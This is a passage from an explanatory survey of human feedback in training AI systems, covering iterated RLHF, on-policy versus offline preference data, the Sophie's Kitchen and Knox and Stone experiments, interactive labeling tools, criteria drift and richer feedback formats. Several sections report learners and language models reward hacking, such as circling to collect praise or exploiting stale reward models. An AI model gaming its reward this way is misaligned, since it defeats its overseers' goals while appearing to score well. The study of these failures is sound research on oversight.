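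Even an update every ten steps is far more often than human labelers could manage. Training on ordinary requests lasted up to 1,500 steps, which allows about 150 updates, compared with Llama 2's five rounds of human feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is closer to collecting human feedback in batches, because it repeated the whole cycle four times. In each round, the current model answered 1,000 requests, a reward model with 7 billion parameters compared the answers in place of people, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then the language model. The reward models trained on these comparisons were far smaller, with 70 or 160 million parameters.

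Reward hacking decreased with each round, but the improvement slowed after about three rounds. A little reward hacking remained after the fourth in every variant of the method the researchers used. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best by far. The old judgments had become incomplete, but they still contained useful information about what the judge liked.

The starting model for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original language model worked reliably but lost the previous round's progress. Continuing from the latest model often failed, because the model didn't recover from reward hacking in an early round. New judgments can therefore correct the reward model without undoing the reward hacking that the language model has already learned.

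Comparisons between the current model's outputs can also be useless. Li and Yan give an example with three possible answers, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. An existing method favors answers whose value relative to A is uncertain, so it tries B and C. But it draws both answers in each pair from the current policy, so it keeps comparing B with C, which doesn't show how either compares with A. With rewards capped at 1 and a penalty of β = 0.05 for moving away from the starting model, there is at least a 16% chance that the method is still stuck after 240 million comparisons.

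They propose comparing one answer from the current model with one from the version just before it. They proved that this avoids the trap in a simplified setting where the model chooses from a fixed list of answers without receiving a request. So even in theory, the most informative comparison isn't always between two answers from the newest model.

### Whether old data can match fresh data

Some of the disadvantage of offline data comes from how developers train on it. DPO normally measures the learner against a fixed copy of the starting model. Liu and colleagues regularly replaced this copy with a recent version of the learner. They also limited how much any one token (a word or part of a word) could affect training. If a token had become more than about 4.5 times as likely as in the copy, or less than 0.22 times as likely, the update used the limit instead.

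With these changes, training Llama3-8B-Instruct on answers other models had written in advance worked about as well as training it on its own fresh answers, and the usual gap in win rate disappeared. The method also worked for math, where a small model that generated new solutions only every 64 steps reached 59.3% accuracy, the same as one that generated them at every step.

Liu and colleagues stress that this doesn't work with all data. Results were significantly worse when they trained on the quarter of answers that the starting model had been least likely to write. The method can work well with answers fairly close to what the model might have written, but it can't show how people would judge behavior that doesn't appear in the data.

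With ordinary DPO, the source of the answers still matters. *CroCo* (2026), a study of training multilingual models on their own outputs, trained EuroLLM-9B on answers from a different model, aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative, whereas training on its own answers had improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the answers' source rather than their quality, although aya-3B is much smaller.

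The best source of answers may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trained models in two rounds, trying their own answers and outside answers in every order. It proposes that outside answers help more at first, when a model is still learning the preferences, and that the model's own answers help more later, when it is refining them. A developer could therefore start with an old dataset and pay for fresh judgments only toward the end.

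### Old data or missing people

The failed Pong learner always learned from its own latest games, and only its reward model was out of date. Lanchantin and colleagues' online models also generated new answers throughout training, but a fixed reward model scored them.

Updating the reward model as well doesn't require a person. In Pong, new comparisons from a program prevented the endless rallies, and in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, comparisons from a larger model reduced reward hacking. An AI labeler could also provide new comparisons. Most of the damage that stale judgments do to training therefore comes from the age of the data rather than the absence of people. Weekly batches of human comparisons, like Anthropic's and Meta's, probably undo much of that damage, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from four rounds with a simulated judge.

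People are harder to replace when the judge is wrong. Ibarz and colleagues could see their learners exploiting the reward model because Atari games have their own score. Most language model tasks have no such independent score, and an AI judge that favors long answers will keep rewarding them even when they come from the current model. A person has to read the current model's output and judge whether it is good.

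None of these experiments compared people who could see the current model with people who couldn't while holding the training data constant, so they don't measure how much oversight people lost when they could no longer see it.

For agents, the cheapest remedy is for developers to have people regularly read a sample of complete runs from the current version, even if automated judges supply nearly all the training data. Short excerpts aren't enough, because ten steps from the middle of a long coding session can all look sensible while the agent repeats itself without making progress, just as every clip of the endless Pong rally looked like good play.

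## Seeing how the learner responds to feedback

A labeler can judge the newest version of a model without knowing how their judgments change it. Live trainers could find out by watching. The kitchen robot in the earlier examples comes from an experiment that looked at whether trainers noticed what their feedback changed and whether doing so made them better teachers.

### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot named Sophie to bake a cake. The simulated kitchen had five objects and about 10,000 possible states, each with two to seven available actions. Participants dragged the mouse up to send a positive reward or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The instructions described all these messages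 as feedback and said that participants couldn't tell Sophie what to do. Participants earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the job Sophie could do alone afterwards.

All but one of them succeeded. (A software error interrupted four people's sessions, and some of the analysis covers only 13 participants.)

The effect of a reward was hard to see. Sophie used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state, and each update corrected 30% of an estimate's error. Suppose every estimate is zero and Sophie turns from the shelf to the oven with nothing in its hands. If the trainer sends −1, the estimate for that turn immediately drops to −0.3. But Sophie is now at the oven, where its next choice depends on other estimates. The trainer can't see the criticism take effect until Sophie returns to the same state at the shelf, perhaps in the next attempt.

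Many participants described Sophie, the robot, as a "stage" learner that made large improvements all at once. Q-learning looks this way to an observer because most of what the robot has learned shows only after it fails and starts over.

Participants also adjusted their teaching. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal write that they had expected feedback to decline during a session, as it did with Cobot. Instead, it increased over the first three quarters of a session, and by the third quarter many participants were giving about one reward per action. In interviews, participants said they gave more once they realized it was helping. Sophie was also improving, which may have given them more to praise, so the trend alone doesn't prove their explanation.

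The object clicks are better evidence. The software recorded which object a participant clicked, but the learner ignored that information. Many participants tried these clicks early on and later stopped, and several said, correctly and without having seen any code, that the clicks didn't seem to work. By contrast, the workers who trained Anthropic's early assistant had hardly any way to notice that the researchers mostly ignored how strongly a worker preferred one reply to the other.

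Watching the learner didn't clear up every misunderstanding. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. An empty bowl on the shelf was not an accomplishment to reward, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that people meant "pick this up next". But the learner credited the reward to Sophie's last action, so if Sophie had just put the eggs back, the participant was teaching it to do that again.

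Participants also praised much more than they criticized. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most people favored praise even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Some believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest others may have given up on criticism because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. In a summary of the researchers' later work, MacQuarrie (2012) reports that praise and criticism evened out once people could also reward the robot itself, which suggests that some of the earlier praise was encouragement.

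### Making the learner easier to read

The researchers then changed Sophie and tested the new versions on people who played the game online.

One version accepted guidance. Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action, and the player could draw a yellow square around an object. Sophie then chose at random among the actions involving that object. Another version responded to criticism by undoing its last action where possible. It could put down something it had just picked up, but it couldn't take eggs back out of the bowl. The table gives averages for each version and the ordinary Sophie that the researchers compared it with. The two experiments had very different starting points, so only the change within each column is meaningful.

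| Measure | Without → with guidance | Without → with undo |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 18.9 → 11.8 | 6.9 → 4.4 |
| Failures before the first success | 18.7 → 11.0 | 6.4 → 3.9 |
| Different states visited | 124 → 63 | 48 → 42 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 → 368 | 256 → 224 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the last one for undo. Guidance gave people a new way to say what they meant. Undo didn't change the signals they could give, but it let them see Sophie respond to criticism immediately. It also got Sophie out of bad situations, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from trainers being better informed.

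A third version showed players when Sophie was unsure. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each of the actions it rated about equally good, so it looked around for longer when it had more such options. Players who saw this gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more of these options, compared with 36% for players who didn't. They gave 79% when Sophie had three or fewer, compared with 85% for the other players. (Moments with exactly three options count toward both figures.) Players who saw Sophie look around therefore gave a larger share of their guidance when Sophie needed it, though Sophie also waited longer at those moments, which gave them more time to help.

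An experiment with a physical robot, Leonardo, suggests when such signals matter most. Participants taught it the names of three colored buttons and then had it switch them all on. With nine participants, Leonardo looked where they pointed, nodded, and showed confusion when it hadn't understood. With another nine, it stared straight ahead and mostly showed what it had learned only when they asked. When at most one thing went wrong, the task took slightly longer with the expressive behavior, at 90 seconds compared with 82. When two or more things went wrong, it took 112 seconds with the expressive behavior and 293 without it. People could see Leonardo looking at the red button when they were naming the blue one, and they fixed the mistake before it affected the rest of the task.

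These groups were tiny, and the researchers divided the sessions by number of errors afterwards. Still, the result suggests that such signals should also be tested on tasks that go badly, because they can look like a waste of time when a task goes smoothly.

### Praise that leads away from the goal

A trainer can see that a lesson is failing without being able to fix it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone examined how trainers' bias toward praise affects a learner that adds up future rewards. They first looked at 46 earlier training sessions in Tetris and Mountain Car. Trainers had given more praise than criticism in 45 sessions and equal amounts in the other. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise even though their programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

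When praise is that common, a learner may earn more of it by going in circles than by finishing, like the robot dog that shuffled back and forth. How much depends on the discount factor γ, which sets the weight of later rewards. Suppose a robot has to walk 19 steps through a maze to a goal, where the attempt ends. The trainer gives 1 point for every step on the right route, and reactions to walking in a circle average 0.5 points per step. The learner compares these totals:

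| γ | Walking to the goal | Circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 50 |
| 1 | 19 | unlimited |

When γ is 0.99, the robot earns more reward by circling than by finishing, even though the trainer clearly preferred the right route at every step. A bigger reward at the goal helps only if it outweighs all the praise the robot would give up by finishing, and when γ is 1 no finite reward is big enough.

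Knox and Stone trained new learners with reward models built from 19 people's feedback in Mountain Car. All 19 learners ended up never reaching the top of the hill when the discount factor γ was 1, as did 18 when it was 0.99. As γ rose, the learners did worse at the task but collected more predicted human reward.

Those 19 people had trained TAMER, which takes only the next reaction into account (γ = 0). They might have taught differently if they had seen the new learners circling. So in a second experiment, 42 people trained a robot live in a maze of 30 squares, with γ values from 0 to 1. Success still fell as γ rose. Some trainers noticed that something was wrong and tried to adapt. One, whose robot had a γ of 0.9, reported that it barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one circle that earned more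 praise than criticism.

This is the best evidence that seeing how a learner responds doesn't always let trainers correct it. The trainers could watch their robots fail, but the cause was a setting they didn't know about and couldn't change.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had the learner treat the task as continuing after it reached the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off the praise. In simple tasks, this reduced the problem and sometimes solved it. The problem returned when the learner updated its estimates more often for nearby states than for distant ones, as learners in larger worlds may have to.

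### Correcting what just went wrong

Seeing a mistake is more useful when people can correct it directly. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) proposed a cycle in which people train a classifier, look at its output, and correct it. The paper's program, Crayons, let people with no machine learning experience paint over parts of a photo to mark them as, say, skin or background. It then classified every pixel and displayed the result. In one example, the classifier first wrongly labeled much of a hand as background. After the user painted more skin in those areas, it wrongly labeled some of the background as skin, which the user fixed with another correction.

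Amershi and colleagues report that most Crayons users said they focused on the parts the program had got wrong. These users therefore added new labels where they would help the current classifier most, without an algorithm choosing for them. A labeler with a fixed list of photos might spend hours marking hands that the classifier already recognized.

With Wekinator, a program for inventing musical instruments, the feedback also changed the people who gave it. A musician records gestures paired with sounds, and a neural network works out which sounds should go with the gestures in between. Students who used it learned to recognize noise in their examples and to record clearer ones. A professional cellist training it to recognize her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed, but only because the classifier performed poorly on her examples.

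Some students also changed their goals to fit what the learner could do. That is a sensible compromise for an instrument, but in oversight it could hide a failure, because a person who drops a requirement the learner can't meet will be more satisfied with the same behavior.

Seeing more of a model's output isn't always better, either. Users of CueFlik, an image classifier, trained significantly better models when they saw only the best and worst matches than when they saw every image in ranked order. In another experiment, CueFlik users also trained better models in the same amount of time when they could review earlier versions and undo their changes. One person who lacked these tools compared working without them to typing without a backspace key.

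Even a well-designed display can fail to show people all the effects of their feedback. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues let people ask a text classifier why it had put a document in a certain category, and then change how much individual words counted. Most participants made their classifiers more accurate, but they had trouble understanding why adjusting one word changed the predictions for documents that seemed unrelated to it. Understanding such side effects is likely to be far harder with a large language model, because training that corrects one mistake can also change its answers to unrelated requests, which someone who sees only the correction would miss.

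### Criteria drift

People who only label also change their minds about what they want. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) studied people who sorted items such as web pages into categories. As they came across cases they hadn't thought of, their idea of the category changed, and their earlier labels no longer matched it. When people could arrange items in groups within each category, they could more easily reconsider a whole group later, and they labeled more consistently.

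In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with language models and named it criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks on a model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them decide on the criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so the practitioners couldn't have written a complete list beforehand.

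A developer who finalizes the instructions before a batch can't include such discoveries in them. Suppose the developer tells the kitchen robot's labelers to prefer whichever clip shows more progress toward a cake. One labeler picks a fast robot that spills flour over a slow, tidy one in 200 pairs. Then the labeler sees a clip of a flour cloud drifting toward a lit gas burner, decides that spills matter after all, and picks the tidy robot in the next 300 pairs.

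In the reward model's training data, 40% of the choices now favor the fast robot and 60% favor the tidy one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points in favor of tidiness. This weak preference matches neither the old standard nor the new one. If the labeler sticks to the instructions instead, the result is worse even though the data look better, because the reward model learns that spilling flour is fine from 500 consistent choices.

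Live shaping doesn't prevent drift, but a trainer who changes their mind can keep criticizing spills until the robot stops spilling. Knox and Stone recommend that TAMER's model give recent reactions more weight so that it can keep up with such changes.

A newer standard isn't necessarily better, because people may raise their standards when a learner improves but may also lower them when they get tired or used to its bad habits. Steady standards are equally ambiguous. The labelers in OpenAI's 2020 summary project stayed consistent, which may mean that their criteria were right from the start or that careful training kept them from acting on anything new. A developer can only find out why standards changed or held steady by asking labelers what they have noticed and letting them revise earlier answers.

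### When researchers do the watching

Developers who train in batches can fairly reply that researchers do see how the model responds, because they test each version and can rewrite the labelers' instructions before the next batch. Anthropic's researchers, for example, caught and partly fixed their early models' tendency to recommend therapy. A researcher who reads a few hundred answers from two versions of a model can spot patterns that someone in a single live session would miss. Researchers can also change γ, which the trainers in the maze experiment could not.

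On this view, researchers rather than labelers now learn what the feedback does, and oversight didn't necessarily suffer. That seems right for mistakes that any attentive reader would recognize. One researcher comparing two versions of the model on a good set of test questions can probably oversee it better than a hundred people giving feedback with sliders.

The reply is weaker when recognizing the mistake takes expertise that the researchers lack. Amershi and colleagues describe a project in which machine learning specialists sorted protein structures into clusters for a group of biochemists. At each meeting, the biochemists pointed out proteins that didn't belong together or clusters that were too small. The specialists adjusted their settings and brought new clusters to the next meeting. The biochemists saw what their comments had changed, but only after a delay and through people who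 couldn't judge the proteins themselves. The specialists found this so inefficient that they developed algorithms for exploring many alternative clusterings in one sitting.

Experts who label a typical batch of comparisons don't see how the agent changes in response. Suppose a tax accountant labels an agent's work and notices that it treats a certain kind of expense incorrectly. The researchers can see how the next version handles these expenses but may not know the correct treatment, while the accountant knows it but never sees the next version. There may then be no one who can tell whether the correction worked. Close contact with researchers, such as the shared chat room in the 2020 summary project, helps only if the expert also sees the new results.

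Just telling people what their work contributes may affect how much of it they do. Users of the film site MovieLens rated more films when the site told them how valuable their ratings were to others. Such messages are an easy way to keep labelers motivated, but a labeler who only hears that the model has improved can't check whether it learned the right thing.

### An overview for raters

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool meant to give raters some of the overview that researchers have. The tool sorts clips of a simulated robot into groups of similar behavior and arranges the groups in a ring. Raters can open any clip or group, place two groups side by side, and choose the one closer to the behavior they want. Colored lines mark comparisons raters have already made, and gray lines mark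 suggested new ones, on which several reward models disagree.

Each choice between groups produces several comparisons. If one group has eight clips and the other has five, the tool forms eight pairs, just enough to use every clip. Using all possible pairs, 40 in this example, often left the robot stuck with a mediocre policy.

Ten people with at least a year of experience in reinforcement learning taught a one-legged robot to hop to the right, once with this tool and once with ordinary pairs. Each session had seven three-minute rounds of feedback. After every round, the software retrained the robot for about two minutes and showed new clips.

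| Result | Ordinary pairs | Overview and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons collected | – | 86.7% more |
| Comparisons that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average final reward | 648 | 1,043 |

The new tool led to a better robot in seven of the ten cases, but with so few participants the difference in reward wasn't statistically significant. Nine of the ten felt they had more control, though they also found the tool harder to use. The participant who trained the best robot called ordinary pairs "less cognitively demanding".

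Kompatscher and colleagues also report that their method raised the final reward by 69.34% in simulations with artificial raters on six tasks. That figure probably overstates the gain with human raters. The artificial rater chose which groups to compare using their true rewards, which a person can only estimate by watching. It also supplied more comparisons, about 690 on average compared with 400. When the researchers gave both methods the same number of comparisons, the remaining advantage was not statistically significant.

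Both tools in the human experiment showed clips of the retrained robot every few minutes, so all participants could see it change. The experiment therefore tested the value of an overview and of control over the comparisons, but it didn't measure what people lose when they never see the next version. The overview could still help with criteria drift, because raters who change their minds can find their earlier choices. It also makes carelessness more harmful, since one hasty decision about two groups can add eight wrong comparisons.

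Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that their design would scale to large language models. Agents' work is also slower to review. A rater can see what a hopping robot is doing at a glance, but may have to read for twenty minutes to follow twenty minutes of an agent's work.

A developer could instead show people the effect of their own corrections. After each round of training, the new version of the agent would repeat the tasks on which an expert had corrected the old one, with copies of the original files and tools, and the expert would see both results. The accountant could then check whether the agent now treats the expense correctly and whether it has started to get something else wrong. This would mostly take extra computing time and perhaps an hour of the accountant's day. It would be worth trying first on work that researchers can't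 judge themselves. The trial should count the harmful mistakes that experts catch, because the experiments with Sophie and the hopping robot measured only how well people taught a skill.

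## What a person can say, and who chooses the moment

A tax accountant who notices an agent's mistake knows which entry is wrong and what it should have been. If the developer only asks which of two runs is better, the training data will include neither fact. The accountant can prefer the run without the mistake, but if both runs contain it, the choice will depend on something else.

### How much an answer conveys

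Information theory measures an answer by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. If a person picks the first of two runs with probability p, the choice carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That comes to 1 bit when p is 50%, and to about 0.47 bits when the answer was 90% predictable.

Suppose one step in an agent's 64-step run is faulty, and each step is equally likely to be the faulty one. An overseer who identifies it gives log₂ 64, or 6, bits of information, even without suggesting a fix. That is as much as six comparisons in which either answer is equally likely to be preferred. A ranking can give more. InstructGPT labelers ranked up to nine answers at a time, and nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so each ranking gave at most 18.5 bits.

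Human mistakes lower these figures. If the overseer names the right step half the time and otherwise picks one of the other 63 at random, the answer conveys about 2 bits instead of 6. A balanced comparison conveys 0.53 bits instead of 1 if the person gets it wrong one time in ten.

Comparisons were also a very efficient use of labelers' time for simulated robots. In the twenty minutes it might take to read a 64-step run, a labeler could compare 300 pairs of short clips at four seconds per pair, for up to 300 bits. Comparing two 64-step runs means reading both, which takes forty minutes and yields at most one bit. After reading both, the overseer could mark the faulty step in a few more seconds.

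The measure also counts information unrelated to the task. A labeler who flips a coin for every pair still produces one full bit each time.

### What people offer when they can say anything

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, studied how ordinary users might advise a program that sorts email. According to Amershi and colleagues, the researchers printed the program's explanations for its predictions on paper so that the program wouldn't look finished and people would criticize it more freely. Participants could respond however they liked.

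They gave about 500 pieces of feedback. Some suggested other features of a message for the program to consider. Others changed how much a feature should count, or what information the program should extract from the text. A corrected label would have conveyed only that the prediction was wrong and what it should have been. Feedback on paper shows what people want to say, but not whether a classifier would improve if it could use all of it.

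People also like to mix methods. Amershi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kaochar and colleagues had people teach a simulated drone to fly missions, while a hidden person produced the drone's responses. Participants could demonstrate a behavior, give feedback, or provide an example of a concept, and could test the drone whenever they wanted. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and participants generally used it after teaching in some other way. Sophie's trainers had no such choice of methods, and many used the reward slider to give guidance anyway.

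Developers of language models collect demonstrations as well as comparisons, but in a separate stage. A labeler who sees two bad answers in a comparison batch usually can't switch to writing a good one.

### Treating every reaction as a choice

A learner that accepts many kinds of feedback needs a way to combine them. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose treating everything a person does as a choice that is evidence about one underlying goal. To do this, the learner needs to know which options the person had and what robot behavior each option stands for.

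| What the person does | Their options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | The two clips | The behavior in the chosen clip |
| Presses stop | Stop, or do nothing | What the robot has done so far, followed by standing still |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have made | The planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any behavior that fits the instruction |
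| Punishes the robot | Reward or punish | The behavior the person had expected instead |

The last row would explain why people punished the alright virtual dog for its usual detour.

Let C be the set of options, ψ(c) the behavior that option c stands for, and r the reward function that describes what the person wants. The probability that the person chooses c is

P(c | r) = e^(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β · r(ψ(c′)))

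where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option stands for several possible behaviors, the formula uses their average reward. A higher β means that the person chooses the best option more reliably. With two clips and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying an open bag of flour past a lit burner. The learner assigns equal probability to two goals, that the person only wants the cake quickly or that they also want to avoid a fire. Carrying on is worth 2 under the first goal and −2 under the second, while stopping is worth 0 under both. With β = 1, the person has a 12% chance of pressing stop if they only care about speed and an 88% chance if they also care about fire. If they press it, the probability the learner assigns to the second goal rises from 50% to 88%.

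Later, the person compares two clips that both end with a cake in the oven. In one, the robot passes the burner, and in the other it takes a longer route worth 1 under either goal. A person who only wanted speed would prefer the longer route 27% of the time, compared with 95% for one who cared about fire. The person picks the longer route, and the learner's estimated probability that the person cares about fire rises to 96%. The stop command and the comparison both contributed to this estimate.

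Jeon and colleagues also use this approach to measure how much the learner expects an answer to reveal about r. They average log₂(P(c | r) / P(c)) over the possible goals and answers, where P(c) is how likely the answer is before the learner knows the goal. An irrelevant answer, such as the result of a coin flip, scores zero because it is equally likely under every goal. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more informative later, for fine-tuning. This supports the usual order of training for language models.

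The weakness is that the learner has to guess what the person could have done. If the person hadn't pressed stop, the same calculation would have lowered the probability that they cared about fire to 12%. That is reasonable if they were watching, but badly wrong if they had left to answer the door. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

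### When the learner asks the questions

A learner that can estimate what an answer would reveal can also choose what to ask. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, tested this with 24 people and a humanoid robot called Simon. Each person taught Simon four concepts by arranging pairs of paper shapes. A "house", for instance, was any pink triangle on top of any square.

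After seeing one house, Simon had to work out which of six features mattered, which were the color, shape and size of each piece. Each feature either matters or doesn't, so 64 rules fit the example. If the teacher next shows an arrangement that differs in all six features and says it isn't a house, Simon can eliminate only one rule, the one under which everything is a house. If Simon instead asks about an arrangement that differs only in the color of the bottom piece, either answer eliminates half the rules. Six such questions are enough to find the right rule. Simon therefore asked about arrangements that split the remaining rules most evenly.

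The researchers compared four versions of the robot. One never asked questions, one asked at every turn, one asked only under certain conditions, and one asked only when the teacher invited it to. The three that asked questions all learned more accurately and from fewer examples than the one that didn't. People also preferred them and found them more intelligent and easier to teach.

But Amershi and colleagues, who include Cakmak, report that people found the constant stream of questions annoying and one-sided, and that it weakened their understanding of how the robot learned. Some admitted that they would "turn their brain off" or "lose track of what they were teaching". These comments came from some of the 24 participants, so they don't show how common the problem is. Amershi and colleagues add that Guillory and Bilmes found something similar with a movie recommendation system.

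A teacher who has lost track can still answer "yes" or "no" correctly, so the learner's accuracy may look fine. But oversight suffers seriously, because the teacher can no longer notice problems that the learner hasn't asked about. Some problems won't prompt a question. Simon asked about arrangements on which its rules disagreed, so it wouldn't have asked about an error that all its remaining rules shared. The 2017 comparison method had the same weakness when it chose pairs on which its reward models disagreed.

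Learners can also ask better questions. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes requests for a label, for a demonstration, and for information about a feature, such as whether the bottom piece's color matters. An agent could ask its overseer which requirement matters most instead of asking for approval at every step. It should still let the overseer raise a problem at any time, because its questions cover only the doubts it has.

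### Whether detailed feedback is worth collecting

Developers had good reasons for restricting people to comparisons. People compare more consistently than they score, and in tests on artificial tasks Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons almost as useful. Comparisons are also easier to check than written critiques, because a program can count how often two labelers make the same choice, while a person has to read the critiques.

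Even so, the labelers in that project often disagreed about which of four outputs was best, and Ziegler and colleagues attributed this partly to the question itself. When every summary has some flaw, a labeler has to decide whether, say, a factual error is worse than a missing topic. The researchers suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it.

Suppose one cake contains eggshell and another is burnt. Two labelers may disagree about which cake is better, but each would probably accept that the other had named a real fault. A third person could then check whether each fault is there. Ziegler and colleagues suggested this for future work but didn't test it.

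*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, by Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, provides some evidence on the tradeoff. Participants checked descriptions of short video clips, and half of the descriptions contained errors. Each person used one of four methods: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, correcting those words, or writing freely. They reviewed up to 100 clips in 30 minutes. The analysis covered 136 people, mostly young adults who took part for extra credit.

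Yes-or-no answers were the fastest by far. Free text scored highest for quality overall, partly because the scoring gave extra credit for accurate details people added. But in the last quarter of the session, people who wrote freely sped up, and their scores fell below those of people who selected or corrected words. Three members of the research team had to score the feedback by hand, which supports the objection that detailed feedback is harder to check.

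The researchers then used the feedback to train two models to judge whether a description matched its video:

| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words corrected | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text gave the largest improvement, but yes-or-no answers gave most of it for much less work. The differences between methods are uncertain because the test used only ten clips. The models' prompts included the person's feedback as well as the description, so the models may have scored higher partly because they could take the answer directly from the feedback.

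In another experiment, a language model rewrote the simpler kinds of feedback as full sentences. Rewriting corrections raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%. Rewriting yes-or-no answers lowered it from 65% to 26%, because the language model had to guess what was wrong and often made something up. If a labeler only said "no", a developer can't recover the reason later.

On this evidence, structured corrections look like the best choice for long sessions. They held their quality better than free text, and they record where the error is and how to fix it. Yes-or-no answers still make sense when outputs are short and the developer needs many judgments. Shahriari and colleagues didn't study agents, though, and neither they nor Ziegler and colleagues measured whether richer feedback helps people catch harmful actions.

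### Why chatbot users rarely explain what went wrong

Chatbot users can type whatever they like, yet they give little feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, only 3.89% of which contained feedback. Much of it was vague, such as "wrong".

They interviewed 16 people to find out why, and identified four barriers:

- Common ground: the chatbot loses track of the goal, and people start a new conversation instead of correcting it.
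- Verifiability: people can't easily check whether an answer is true or whether the chatbot has followed their correction, so they often skip the check.
- Communication: people know that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask what they mean.
- Informativeness: people say too little for the chatbot to fix the problem, often just repeating the request.

Some of the less experienced users hadn't realized they could give feedback. Others gave up because it was quicker to restart or finish the work themselves. That is rational for someone who just wants an essay finished, but it leaves the developer without an explanation of what went wrong.

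Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface in which people could comment on particular passages, undo changes, compare versions, and get help turning a vague complaint into an instruction. Twenty people completed one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT.

| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Said specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
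| Were clearly expressed | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All of these differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant. But people rated the resulting texts about the same, at 3.91 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT. They also found FeedbackGPT more work to use, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

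The experiment showed that a better interface can get people to say more, but not that what they said led to better results. The feedback affected only the current conversation, so whether it would have been good training data is also unknown. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on it, and other researchers have begun to train models on users' messages.

### Small choices for large tasks

Someone who can't explain what is wrong with one paragraph will have even more trouble specifying a whole website. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that helps non-experts specify what they want before a coding agent starts work.

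The person begins with a simple request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site. The system divides the task into a tree of topics and works through them one at a time, asking the person to select or rank options. The person can also answer that they don't care or don't know. After each topic, the system summarizes their preferences and revises the remaining topics to fit. At the end, a model writes a detailed requirements document.

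To test the method, Zhou and colleagues wrote requirements documents based on real websites and treated each one as what a user secretly wanted. The score was the share of those requirements that appeared in the new document. In the main test, which covered 37 cases, the AI model DeepSeek-R1 simulated the non-expert overseers with access to the hidden document, and another AI model did the scoring.

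| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary conversation. Compared with the coding tool that asked no questions, Gemini's gain was about 19%, and Claude's was only about two percentage points.

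The simulated users also imitated people imperfectly. When Zhou and colleagues gave human annotators the same questions, the annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 matched 68% of the answers they agreed on. GPT-5 and Claude couldn't simulate users because they wouldn't answer "I don't care" or "I don't know."

Simulated users also helped train the system to ask better questions. It received a penalty whenever the user answered "don't care", and its average score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the hidden document raised the score to 55.9%.

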